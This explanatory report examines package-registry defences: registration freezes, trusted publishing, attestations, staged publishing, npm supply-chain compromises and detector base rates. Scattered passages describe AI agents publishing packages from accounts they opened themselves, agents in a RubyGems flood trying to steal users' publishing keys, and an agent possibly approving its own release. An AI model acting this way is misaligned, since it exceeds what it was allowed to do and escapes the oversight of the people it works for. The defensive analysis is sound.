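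The same delay could be much more effective against an agent with one task to finish. A wait of a few days would have outlasted Mythos 5's session, and a registry that made the agents on RubyGems wait until the next day would probably have been of little use to them. But an operator who keeps a stock of older accounts, or an agent that can resume its work later, would wait.

Honest newcomers would have to wait too. A few days matter little for most first packages, but the delay would be a nuisance for someone who needs to share code that day. The registry could let people skip the wait if an established publisher vouches for them, but this would give abusers a reason to target those publishers.

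### Closing registration

When other checks fail, a registry can stop opening accounts. In 2018, PyPI built one switch to block new users and another to block new projects. It used one or both at least three times between May 2023 and March 2024 (Pingoru, *PyPI new user and new project registrations temporarily suspended*, 2023; Pingoru, *PyPI new user registration temporarily suspended*, 2023; Python Infrastructure, *PyPI New User Registration and New Project Creation Temporarily Suspended*, 2024).

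| Registry and dates | What it closed | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI, 20 to 21 May 2023 | New accounts and new projects | About 30 hours |
| PyPI, 27 December 2023 to 2 January 2024 | New accounts | Nearly six days |
| PyPI, 28 March 2024 | New accounts and new projects | Under 11 hours |
| RubyGems, 12 to 16 May 2026 | New accounts | Nearly four days |

In both 2023 freezes, PyPI said malicious users and projects were arriving faster than it could deal with them, "especially with multiple PyPI administrators on leave". The Stack took the May freeze as a sign of how thinly staffed such services are. A freeze stops new accounts from arriving while a small team cleans up, and it works equally well against people, bots and agents.

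If PyPI had closed only sign-ups when the inbox.ru uploads began, all 254 existing accounts could have kept publishing. Blocking new projects as well would have stopped them, but it would have disrupted honest developers more. With nearly 900 new projects a day on PyPI in 2026, a 30-hour freeze would delay about 1,100 of them, including some from developers who have used the registry for years.

Freezes also let attackers cause disruption, since anyone who can flood a registry can get it to turn away every newcomer. The protection ends when the freeze does, as the June uploads to RubyGems showed. A freeze is therefore most useful when the registry fixes a flaw in the meantime, as RubyGems did with its email confirmation.

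### Whom strict checks keep out

The main objection to stricter checks is that they shut out honest developers who are poor, need to stay anonymous or live in certain countries. PyPI's history supports this objection. The CAPTCHA it used until 2018 kept out people in China regardless of their conduct, and when PyPI restored it in 2023, it acknowledged that it still needed a check that worked there. Its email bans turned away every new user with an address at a banned domain.

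Phone checks that deter abusers can also deter legitimate developers. In Japan and Australia, rules that require photo ID for a SIM card help make fake accounts expensive, but they also tie each number to a named person. A developer who could be punished for publishing a privacy tool, for example, may be unwilling to give a registry such a number. Where SIM cards are cheap and anonymous, that developer risks less by giving a number, but the check hardly hinders an abuser.

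If PyPI checked sign-ups through a payment or phone company that refused to serve certain sanctioned countries, it could also exclude developers whom its terms can let in. The terms forbid use that breaks American sanctions law, but they allow the Python Software Foundation to admit people in some sanctioned countries under US government authorisations, according to a copy posted by Dr_Jeff in *The service is only available in some countries approved by its government*.

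A registry can apply strict checks only to publishing and leave reading and reporting open to everyone. Anyone can already install from PyPI without an account. Easy reporting also helps security. For example, PyPI's administrators learned of the inbox.ru campaign from a user whose AI model had recommended a nonexistent project.

A case from Wine, a project that lets Windows programs run on Linux, shows the value of a separate channel for reporting sign-up problems. In *Unable to create account*, Chouskie reported that Wine's code host had refused a sign-up, apparently because of an outlook.com address. Chouskie could report this because Wine's bug tracker, a separate site, had accepted an outlook.com address.

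The reply protects users and people who report problems, but not developers who want to publish and can't pass the check. A registry could accept any one of several proofs from these developers. Someone without a suitable phone could then use a long-standing email address, or a credential that proves they are a unique person without identifying them. However, abusers would choose whichever proof was easiest to get.

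A service can also close registration and have staff create accounts on request. Arch Linux's *Rate limit our securit tracker* carries a notice that the project, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, had closed registration because of spam and would create accounts for newcomers who asked by email. This suits a service that gets a handful of requests a day. A large registry would need more staff to answer requests, and an AI agent can write a persuasive one as easily as a person can.

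## Publishing credentials tied to a build workflow: trusted publishing, attestations and human approval

At every upload, a registry has to decide whether the sender may publish under that package's name. The traditional proof is an API token, which works for anyone who holds it, including a thief. Akeyless, which sells tools for managing secrets, describes a 2026 attack that used one compromised npm token to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in 22 minutes. *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026) reports 119,000 downloads of tampered releases of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, before PyPI quarantined them. Some of the agents behind the RubyGems flood also tried to steal users' publishing keys.

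Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with short-lived credentials. The maintainer names a build workflow in advance, and the registry gives that workflow a new credential for each release. This protects existing packages from people who don't own them. It doesn't screen newcomers, so it would not have hindered Mythos 5, which published a new package from its own account.

### How a workflow gets a credential

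Many projects build and release their software on a hosted build service such as GitHub Actions. The maintainer writes a workflow, a file in the repository that lists the steps, and the service runs it when a specified event occurs, such as a change to the code. Trusted publishing relies on OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one online service confirm an identity to another.

1. The maintainer logs in to the registry and registers the workflow. For a project on GitHub, npm asks for the owner's name, the repository's name and the workflow's filename. An optional field names an environment, a GitHub feature that can make a job wait for approval or run only from certain branches.
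2. When the workflow runs, it requests an identity token from GitHub. The token is a short list of facts about the run, called claims, with GitHub's digital signature.
3. The workflow sends the token to the registry, which verifies the signature and compares the claims with the maintainer's settings. If they match, the registry returns a publishing credential. On npm this credential expires within minutes, according to Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*.
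4. The workflow uploads the package with this credential, and the registry accepts it.

The table shows what such a token might contain for my-repo, a repository owned by the user octocat. The names and ID number come from an example by GitHub (2026).

| Claim | Example value | What the check rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | GitHub's token service | Tokens that somebody else signed |
| Audience | The npm registry | Tokens meant for another service, such as a cloud provider |
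| Repository | octocat/my-repo | Builds in any other repository, including copies of this one |
| Repository ID | 456789 | A new repository that has taken over an old one's name |
| Workflow file | publish.yml | Other workflows in the same repository, such as test runs |
| Environment | release | Runs outside that environment, if the maintainer filled in the field |
| Branch | main | Nothing, because npm's form has no field for it |
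| Expiry time | Minutes after issue | Later reuse of a copied token |

npm relies on the repository's name alone until the workflow's first successful upload, and it accepts a workflow with the right filename from any branch. These two rows of the table matter for the failures described below.

Registering a trusted workflow doesn't cancel a package's old tokens. According to npm's documentation, npm still accepts tokens and manual uploads unless the maintainer chooses to disallow tokens, although GitHub (2025) wrote when trusted publishing reached npm in July 2025 that only the authorised workflow would be able to upload. Since September 2026 a package can also have several trusted workflows, and a match with any one of them is enough to publish, so the package's security depends on the least restrictive one (GitHub, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026).

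A package must already exist on npm before its owner can register a workflow, so the first version must be published another way. PyPI's scheme also supports first uploads, as one of its designers pointed out in feross's forum thread *NPM to implement staged publishing after turbulent shift off classic tokens*. A new publisher on PyPI, whether a person or an agent, may therefore never need a stored token.

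Trusted publishing also works only with certain build services. npm's documentation covers machines hosted by GitHub and GitLab, but not machines that a project runs itself. In 2025 PyPI extended its scheme to organisations' self-managed GitLab installations and their own identity services. Developers whose setup isn't supported still need tokens.

### Attestations

The registry's check happens once, at upload, and users cannot repeat it. As Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) points out, PyPI can't publish the identity token as evidence, because anyone who copied it before it expired could pose as the workflow. Users can instead check an attestation, a signed statement attached to the package identifying the source and workflow that produced it.

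Most attestations use Sigstore, a free public signing service. The workflow creates a temporary signing key and sends Sigstore its OIDC token. Sigstore returns a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the key to the workflow's identity. The workflow then signs a fingerprint of the package file, which would change if anyone altered the file, and discards the key. Sigstore records the signing in a public log so outsiders can notice signatures that shouldn't exist. Sigstore calls this method keyless signing because maintainers have no long-term key to guard.

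PyPI completed its support for attestations, as defined in the Python standard PEP 740, in November 2024. By then, projects had published more than 20,000 of them, according to PyPI (2024). A project that uses trusted publishing with the standard GitHub Action, a ready-made upload step, produces attestations by default. Attestations replaced PGP signatures, which required users to find out independently whose key had signed a package.

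npm's version follows SLSA, a framework for describing how software was built, and goes by the name of provenance. It records the repository and the workflow that produced the package. npm generates it automatically for trusted publishing, but only if both the repository and the package are public. A missing attestation is therefore weak evidence of tampering, since the package may simply come from a private repository or a maintainer's laptop. It is more suspicious when earlier versions of the same package had one.

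A valid attestation is useful only to someone who knows what it should contain. If a user knows that a package comes from a certain repository's main branch, an attestation that names a different repository or branch is a warning. For an unfamiliar package, the user learns where the code came from but not whether to trust that source.

### How much of each registry it covers

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and RubyGems followed that December. Both npm and crates.io, the Rust registry, added it in July 2025, and NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET, followed that September.

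The most useful figures come from PyPI (2025), which counted about 45,000 projects with trusted publishing in November 2025 and more than 50,000 by the end of the year. But uploaders still used a stored token for nearly four-fifths of the files PyPI received in 2025. There are no comparable figures for RubyGems, crates.io or NuGet.

The only data for npm come from a small sample. Commit's *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing* examined the 27 most-downloaded packages in May 2026 and reported that about half lacked trusted publishing. But Commit, which scores packages for risk, checked for provenance, which npm offered to token users before trusted publishing existed. Some of the packages counted as using trusted publishing may therefore still publish with tokens.

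Adoption is slow partly because it is voluntary. InfoQ (2026) observed that GitHub has made npm's moderate protections automatic but left the strongest ones, trusted and staged publishing, opt-in. The packages that most need protection may be those whose maintainers no longer follow announcements about these features.

### Retiring stored tokens

GitHub began phasing out npm's long-lived tokens after a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through the registry in September 2025. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) proposes limiting publishing to three methods: from a maintainer's computer with two-factor authentication, with a token that lasts seven days, or through trusted publishing.

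The rules that followed were a little looser. From October 2025, new npm tokens with permission to publish expired after seven days by default, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). Maintainers could choose up to 90 days, whereas previously there had been no maximum. On 9 December GitHub revoked all "classic" tokens, the older and less restricted kind, and command-line logins began to create two-hour sessions (GitHub, *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025).

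Shorter token lifetimes help most against old leaks, such as a token that has sat in a forgotten file for two years, but they do little against a fast attack. The thief who pushed 639 versions in 22 minutes would have had time to do the same with a seven-day token.

Automated builds can't answer a login challenge, so npm also lets maintainers create tokens that skip the second factor. A thief with one of these tokens could once create more tokens or add a new maintainer, and so take over the account. GitHub blocked both actions on 31 July 2026 (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). It also stopped these tokens from changing a package's trusted-publishing settings, which a thief could have used to register their own workflow. The tokens can still publish directly until about January 2027.

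*Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that NuGet cut the lifetime of its keys from 365 days to 30. Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old, so someone with stolen credentials can't add a malicious file to an older release that users already trust.

### Two-factor login and staged release

PyPI has required a second login factor since 1 January 2024. npm first required one for the maintainers of its most popular packages, then planned to extend the requirement to maintainers of any package with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents, according to GitHub's *Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account*.

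A second factor protects a person's account from someone who has stolen the password, but it doesn't stop an agent that opened the account itself, because the agent also sets up the factor. Mythos 5 published on PyPI more than two years after its two-factor requirement took effect. Software can calculate the six-digit codes used by phone apps from a stored secret, whereas a physical key usually needs someone to touch it. More than 52% of PyPI's active users had a phishing-resistant factor by the end of 2025, and GitHub plans to move npm's users from app codes to phishing-resistant factors. Both registries chose these factors to defeat fake login pages, but they would also make it harder for an agent to act alone with its user's account.

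Staged publishing requires a person to approve a new version before its release. The workflow uploads the version to a queue, where nobody can install it. A maintainer can then inspect the files, and approves or rejects the version with a second authentication factor. npm made this generally available on 22 May 2026, and GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining it with trusted publishing. The maintainer can let a trusted workflow stage versions but not publish them directly. Since September, the approval button has also stayed disabled until npm's malware scan finishes.

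Since September 2026, projects that can't use trusted publishing have had a similar option, a token that can stage new versions but not publish them. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that anyone holding the token can still mark versions as deprecated and move labels such as "latest", which determine the version that most users get. Gooding's *NuGet Adds Staged Publishing After Years of Patch Tuesday Release Delays* (2026) reports that NuGet added staged publishing in December 2026.

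This arrangement suits agents that work openly for a user. The agent can prepare and stage a release, while the user keeps the second factor on a separate device and decides whether to approve it. It offers less protection against agents acting without permission. An agent that controls the whole account may be able to approve its own release. npm also publishes an empty placeholder as soon as anyone stages a package that doesn't yet exist, so an agent could claim a package name before any person had approved anything.

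Approval also works only if maintainers check what they approve. npm is introducing batches, which let a maintainer approve up to 100 packages with one login challenge. If the stolen token had only allowed staging, the 323 packages would have waited in the queue, but a maintainer who approved them without checking could have released one malicious version of each with four challenges. Batches make sense for large projects that release many packages together, but a careless approval also does the most damage in those projects.

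### What a valid credential proves

Matching claims show that the publishing request came from a particular workflow in a particular repository. Anyone who controls a repository can set this up, including an agent with its own GitHub account. The agent's package would then carry a genuine attestation that correctly names the agent's repository. Investigators would have a second account to examine, but users couldn't tell from the attestation whether the code is safe.

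A match also doesn't show that a person decided to publish. A maintainer might let a coding agent change code on a branch from which the project releases automatically. If the agent adds something harmful, by mistake or because someone has manipulated it, the workflow will build and publish it under the project's name. The registry receives the same kind of token as it would for a person's change.

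*Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), written after the axios compromise, argues that proof of who published a package, and how, does not protect users from an attacker who deceives its maintainer.

For security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers, the OpenJS Foundation recommends publishing from a maintainer's own computer with a strong second factor, because build services have more hidden parts that can go wrong. The drawbacks are slower releases and credentials stored on a personal machine, where malware can also reach them. If a workflow instead publishes to a queue and a maintainer approves the release from another device, an attacker would have to compromise both the build and the maintainer's login.

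### The npm name-matching flaw

In October 2026 the security company Bloom Security disclosed that more than 1,500 npm packages had been open to takeover through trusted publishing. npm identified a trusted repository by its owner and name. If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could take the old name, and npm would treat that person's workflow as the maintainer's. Bloom demonstrated the takeover on its own package.

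GitHub's identity tokens already contained permanent ID numbers that would have revealed the switch, but npm ignored them until the workflow's first successful upload, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). Enabling trusted publishing therefore left a package vulnerable if its maintainers registered a repository but never published from it.

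GitHub knew about the general problem before Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June. In April it had announced that it would add permanent IDs to the main identity claim in its tokens, because the new owner of a recycled name might otherwise get into cloud accounts that still trusted the previous owner. GitHub confirmed the npm flaw three days after Bloom's report, and the fix arrived on 2 October. A newly registered workflow now loses its permission to publish if it doesn't publish successfully within 48 hours, and its first upload ties the package to the repository's permanent ID.

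Zorz notes that GitHub did not say whether it had also tied settings to permanent IDs for workflows that had already published. It's unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw. An attestation would have given users little warning, because it would have shown the repository name they expected.

The exposed packages together had about a million downloads a month, or fewer than 700 each on average. Bloom argues that such obscure packages still matter because coding agents install so many packages. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. Bloom sells security to such companies. It also says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages, though a package exposed to takeover isn't necessarily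 malicious.

### Campaigns that spread from package to package

The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages, which then infected more developers. It reached 195 packages and more than 500 versions, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. Trusted publishing, which had been available on npm for less than two months, could have helped, because a project that uses it and disallows tokens has no publishing token to steal. PyPI found some of its users' tokens exposed in compromised repositories and revoked them, with no sign of malicious use.

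In 2026 attackers adapted by running code inside the build service, taking the short-lived identity token there and acting as the trusted build system, Boris Cipot of the security company Black Duck told SC Media. When GitHub launched trusted publishing on npm, it wrote that the new credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused", but an attacker already inside the build does not need to keep a token for later.

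On 1 June 2026, an attacker used a compromised GitHub account belonging to an employee of Red Hat, a large software company, to publish malicious versions of at least 32 npm packages. The packages together had about 80,000 downloads a week, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker added a fake release workflow to short-lived branches, where the rules protecting the main branch didn't apply. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that npm accepted the uploads because the workflow had the right filename, which npm trusts on any branch. The attestations were valid and recorded the short-lived branches, but nobody checked them.

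Trusted publishing was in use here and did not help, but a stricter configuration might have. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* points to the environment field, the only optional one on npm's form, which many maintainers leave blank. If a maintainer names an environment there and restricts it on GitHub to the main branch, a workflow on another branch can't publish.

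That setting would not have stopped the attack of 4 August 2026 on keyv and related packages, which have more than 500 million downloads a week. The attacker got malicious code into the main branch, and the project's own release workflow published it with valid signatures and provenance, according to Raj (2026) of the security company Endor Labs. The same malware then appeared in hundreds of other packages under several maintainers' accounts. A stage-only workflow, which npm had offered since May, would have held the first malicious versions until a maintainer approved them.

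Later that month, an attacker also published packages with valid provenance through the legitimate workflow of a code-generation tool called openapi-react-query-codegen, according to The CyberSec Guru. npm removed ten versions, according to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026). In September, researchers linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to another compromised package with valid provenance, according to Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026). Attackers have also automated this method. Zero Hunt's *IronWorm npm* summarises a June report by the security company JFrog on a worm that spreads by obtaining trusted-publishing tokens from the builds it infects.

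A token stolen from a laptop or a log works until it expires or someone revokes it, often for every package the maintainer owns, while a workflow's credential lasts minutes and covers only packages that trust the workflow. These cases therefore don't show that stored tokens are safer, especially since published reports describe successful attacks and don't count the thieves who found no token to steal. The 2026 campaigns do show that the repository is now what needs defending, because anyone who can change a release workflow, or the code it builds, can publish.

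GitHub has since restricted two ways for outsiders to start a workflow. npm now rejects identity tokens from workflows started by a comment on an issue. It already rejected them from workflows started by pull_request_target, a trigger that can run a project's workflow when an outsider proposes a change. From 2 December 2026, GitHub Actions blocks pull_request_target by default in public repositories. These changes would not have helped Red Hat, because the attacker had an employee's account.

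### Microsoft's Agent Framework

On 17 November 2026 someone published two malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. The first appeared at 20:35 UTC and the second 33 minutes later. Both were gone by 21:30, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026). The releases contained a program that stole credentials every time Python started, even if the user never ran the toolkit.

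Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* estimates that the releases were available for about 45 minutes. The package has about 41,000 downloads a week, which averages to about 180 in 45 minutes. Some of those users would have avoided the malicious releases by requesting a specific older version, and some downloads would have come from mirrors and scanners.

It isn't known whether trusted publishing was in use or whether it failed. That day, Read wrote that the cause was unconfirmed. Five days later, Microsoft still had not explained how the attacker got in, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*. The attacker might have stolen a stored token, which trusted publishing is designed to make unnecessary, or might have taken over a trusted workflow, as in the Red Hat case. Attestations could help show which happened. If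 earlier releases had them and the two malicious ones did not, a stolen token would be more likely.

The malware in the second release looked for passwords, cloud keys and the identity tokens that GitHub workflows can request for trusted publishing. A project that installed that release during a build could have let an attacker publish its packages, even if it stored no tokens. Maintainers can reduce this risk by splitting the work into separate jobs. The first job installs outside packages and builds the project's package, without permission to request an identity token. The second job uploads the built package and installs nothing.

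## How common malicious packages are, and what that does to a detector's accuracy

A valid publishing credential doesn't show that a package is safe, so registries and security companies also scan the code. Because malicious packages are rare, most of the packages a detector flags can be harmless even if it flags only a small share of harmless packages. On PyPI, about one release in 425 was malicious over 37 days in 2025. At that rate, a detector that flags 1% of harmless releases raises about four false alarms for each malicious release.

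The base rate is the share of examined packages that are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious packages that a detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless packages that it flags. Precision, the share of flagged packages that are malicious, matters most to the people who review them.

### Counts for each registry

The best figures are for PyPI, which gained about 360 new projects a day in 2025 and more than 900 a day by mid-2026, according to Larson. bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Packaging Summit Recap* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of about 24,000 a month, or 800 a day, up from about 8,000 a month. Existing projects also publish new versions. For *One Detector Fits All* (2025), Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues collected about 2,500 releases a day from PyPI's public feeds in spring 2025, leaving out packages without source code.

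One study found 216 malicious releases in 37 days, or nearly six a day. It relied on two public databases of malicious packages and a manual check of everything its detectors reported as malicious. Malware that neither the databases nor the detectors caught would count as harmless, so the true number could be higher.

Security vendors' counts for PyPI are of the same order of magnitude. ReversingLabs found 891 malicious packages there in 2025, down from 1,575 in 2024, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). The security company Safety counted 136 in December 2025 alone, according to Aguirre's *Open Source Supply Chain Threats*. PyPI itself handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, but several people may report the same package.

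GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* counts 7,197 npm malware advisories in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. The data company Databricks studied roughly 5,400 malicious npm packages published from December 2025 to October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reported 619 in April 2026 (*Amazon Inspector Security Research*, 2026). We can't calculate the share of new npm packages that are malicious from these counts, because there is no matching figure for how many new packages are published a day.

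RubyGems gives less detail. Haught wrote in *Update on Malicious Gems Removal* that its systems detect 70–80% of the packages it ultimately removes. This figure leaves out any malicious package that nobody found, so it isn't the systems' recall.

| Registry and period | Malicious packages | Average per day | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI, 31 March to 6 May 2025 | 216 releases | 5.8 | Montaruli and colleagues (academic and industry researchers) |
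| PyPI, 2025 | 891 | 2.4 | ReversingLabs (vendor), in Security Boulevard |
| PyPI, December 2025 | 136 | 4.4 | Safety (vendor), in Aguirre |
| npm, 2025 | 7,197 advisories | 20 | GitHub, which runs npm |
| npm, December 2025 | 1,092 | 35 | Safety (vendor), in Aguirre |
| npm, April 2026 | 619 | 21 | AWS (vendor) |
| npm, December 2025 to October 2026 | About 5,400 | 16 | Databricks (vendor), in EconoTimes |
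| RubyGems, May 2026 | More than 500 | Mostly one flood | RubyGems |

### Why some totals are far larger

Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* reports more than 454,600 new malicious packages in 2025, over 99% of them on npm. That is about 60 times GitHub's count, and much of the difference is spam. Sonatype classes 55.9% of the packages as repository abuse, such as farming cryptocurrency rewards or seeking clicks on spam links, and 27.5% as potentially unwanted, which includes empty packages. Only 3.9%, or about 17,700 packages, stole passwords, keys or other secrets.

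A large part of the total comes from one campaign. In autumn 2025, AWS researchers found more than 150,000 npm packages linked to tea.xyz, a scheme that rewards open-source developers with cryptocurrency. According to AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*, the packages contained no overtly malicious code. AWS still submitted them to OpenSSF's malicious-packages dataset, a public list that security tools use, and each received a malicious-package identifier.

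The flood still makes up most of that data. Twinkle (2026), an AI agent writing on its owner's blog, counted about 214,000 malicious-package records for npm and 12,000 for PyPI in OSV, which includes the OpenSSF reports. The counts are approximate because Twinkle used a keyword search. They suggest that token farming accounts for around 70% of npm's records. None of the npm counts in the table is large enough to include the flood.

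Some counts differ widely even when spam is excluded. Veracode's *Threat Research Year In Review* reports 206,632 packages with "critical malware" in 2025 and lists 61,801 spam packages separately. The malware figure alone is nearly 29 times GitHub's, although Veracode's count covers several registries.

Vendors' totals also vary too much to show a trend in attacks. Sonatype found 34,319 malicious packages in the third quarter of 2025 (Sonatype, *Open Source Malware Surges 140% in Q3 as Attackers Target Data*, 2025) and 21,764 in the first quarter of 2026 (Sonatype, 2026). Its running total then rose from 1.35 million to more than 1.8 million in three months (Sonatype, *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index*, 2026), which implies about 450,000 additions, mainly repository abuse and trojans on npm.

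PyPI's yearly removals show similar jumps. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) gives 65 removed projects in 2019, about 27,000 in 2021 and about 12,000 in 2022, including spam. Most of the 2021 removals involved dependency confusion.

The OpenSSF dataset numbers its reports in sequence, so the highest number gives a rough ceiling on the total for 2026. It was at least 3,693 by 13 May, and OSV's *Vulnerability Database* later showed 18,757, across all registries. Some reports turn out to be wrong, and the dataset keeps a folder of withdrawn ones. The dataset also isn't independent of GitHub's count, because when GitHub began importing it, more than half of the new npm reports each month had come from GitHub's own advisories, according to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*.

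### Malicious shares of packages, downloads and agents' uploads

Probably about 1% of new packages on PyPI in 2025 were malicious. ReversingLabs' count amounts to 0.7% of the year's 130,000 new projects. The 2,000 malware reports would amount to 1.5%, but that is likely too high because of duplicates. The malicious share of releases is lower, at 0.24% in Montaruli and colleagues' data, because releases include routine updates to established packages.

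The malicious share of all packages on a registry at any moment is much smaller, because the registry keeps removing malicious ones. If six malicious packages arrive each day and each stays up for a day, only about six are present at once. That is less than one in 20,000 of the projects PyPI gained in 2025 alone. Malware that nobody reports stays longer and raises the share. Copies can also remain on mirrors after the registry removes the original. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 malicious packages in major PyPI mirrors using its detector, PyGuard.

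Most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages (PyPI, 2026), but malware added to an established package can get far more downloads. After attackers added malware to the established packages LiteLLM and telnyx, the compromised LiteLLM releases had 119,000 downloads. That was three times as many as the 219 malicious packages that PyGuard's developers reported in 2024 had in three months. In the Databricks study, hijacked legitimate packages were 7% of the malicious npm packages but accounted for more than 99% of the recorded download exposure.

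A registry that scans only new projects would therefore miss the attacks that reach the most people. But scanning only popular packages would miss most attacks. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) found that account takeovers made up less than 10% of weekly malware reports for most of early 2026, before a surge in May.

Nobody appears to have measured the malicious share of uploads made by AI agents. A researcher would need to know which uploads agents made, including the harmless ones that attract no attention. In the RubyGems flood the share was roughly a quarter (more than 500 of more than 2,000), but people investigated that incident because it caused trouble, so it is weak evidence about agents in general.

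Figures for malicious agent skills don't show how common malicious uploads by agents are. OpenSourceMalware analysed 707 malicious skills on ClawHub, a public registry of skills, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one malicious family had 1.7 million installs on another registry, skills.sh. Agents use these skills, but people may have uploaded them. Neither figure comes with the total number of skills, which is needed to calculate a base rate.

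### Working out precision

Bayes' rule gives a detector's precision from the other three measures:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a registry receives 1,000 new packages in a day, 5 of them malicious. Its detector catches 95% of malicious packages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These figures are assumed, though a malicious share of 0.5% is close to the estimates for new projects on PyPI.

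On average, the detector catches 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 malicious packages a day and wrongly flags 0.01 × 995 = 9.95 harmless ones. Of the roughly 15 packages it flags, 32% are malicious. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, the detector wrongly flags about one package a day, and 83% of the packages it flags are malicious.

Improving recall barely raises precision here. A detector that caught all five malicious packages but kept the 1% false-positive rate would still have a precision of 33%. Developers who want to save reviewers' time would do better to reduce false positives.

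Growth in harmless uploads lowers a detector's precision further. If the registry received 3,000 packages a day instead of 1,000, with the same 5 malicious ones, precision would fall from 32% to 14%. PyPI's monthly intake of new projects has roughly tripled, according to bernat.tech, though the number of malicious ones has probably grown too. AI tools and agents could therefore make malware harder to find even if they publish only useful software.

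AI-written code may also raise the false-positive rate if it looks unusual to a detector. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026), by the developer of a malware scanner, attributes a 30% rise in weekly releases since 2025 to AI. A registry would need to remeasure its detector's false-positive rate as the mix of packages changes.

### What happened on PyPI's live feed

PyPI began a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false alarms. Vu and colleagues interviewed the registry's maintainers for *Bad Snakes*, a 2023 study of malware scanning on PyPI. According to Montaruli and colleagues, the maintainers had about 20 minutes a week to review alerts, and Vu and colleagues suggested allowing about a minute for each alert.

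Montaruli and colleagues designed their detector with that limit in mind. It uses machine learning to score features of a package's code, such as calls to sensitive functions and signs of hidden text. Users can set the minimum score that triggers an alert. The table shows how the detector performed at different settings on PyPI releases from spring 2025.

| Maximum false-positive rate | Malicious releases caught, out of 216 | False alarms in 37 days | Precision |
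|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 (91%) | 9,152 | 2% |
| 1% | 180 (83%) | 781 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 92 (43%) | 81 | 53% |
| 0.05% | 77 (36%) | 35 | 69% |

At the 0.1% setting, the detector raised fewer than five alerts a day, and just over half were correct. But it missed 124 of the 216 malicious releases. A stricter setting on this detector cuts false alarms but also lets more malware through, whereas recall stayed the same in the worked example.

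Montaruli and colleagues argue that the 0.1% setting fits the 20-minute budget because the false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week. But reviewers also have to check the correct alerts, since they don't know in advance which alerts are false. At a minute each, all the alerts would take about 33 minutes a week. The 1% setting would take about three hours a week, which is feasible for PyPI's full-time safety engineer, and it would catch nearly twice as many malicious releases.

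A company that uses a fixed set of packages can tolerate a much looser setting. In a second trial, Montaruli and colleagues ran the detector on 1,596 releases of 584 packages that a multinational software company uses. At the 10% setting it raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, or 1.24 a day.

That is an actual false-positive rate of 2.9%, well below the 10% that the same setting allowed on PyPI as a whole, probably because established packages look less suspicious than new ones. No attack hit any of the company's packages during the trial, so precision was zero. The company might still think the few minutes a day worthwhile, since one compromised release could do it far more harm.

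### Why balanced test sets flatter detectors

Researchers often test detectors on roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless packages. MalwareBench, the collection that Montaruli and colleagues used, has 3,190 malicious Python packages and 3,368 harmless ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, their detector caught 95% of the malicious packages. With such an even mix, its precision is about 99%.

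The same model had 17% precision and 68% recall on a live PyPI feed of 122,398 releases from late 2024. If recall had stayed at 95%, precision would still have been only about 22%. Most of the drop in precision therefore comes from malicious packages being rarer in the live feed, not from the detector missing newer malware.

The fall in recall has other causes. Attackers change their methods, so an old collection doesn't represent current malware. When Montaruli and colleagues added the late-2024 packages to the training data, their final detector's recall on the spring 2025 feed rose from 71% to 83%. Attackers also often publish many near-identical packages, so a random split of a collection can put copies of one package in both the training and test data, which may make the test too easy.

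Other detectors have shown similar falls. Montaruli and colleagues cite Cerebro, which uses a language model trained on sequences of malicious behaviour. Its precision dropped from about 95% in testing to about 18% on real packages. An earlier detector by Ladisa and colleagues had a precision of 4.4% in a ten-day trial on PyPI and npm.

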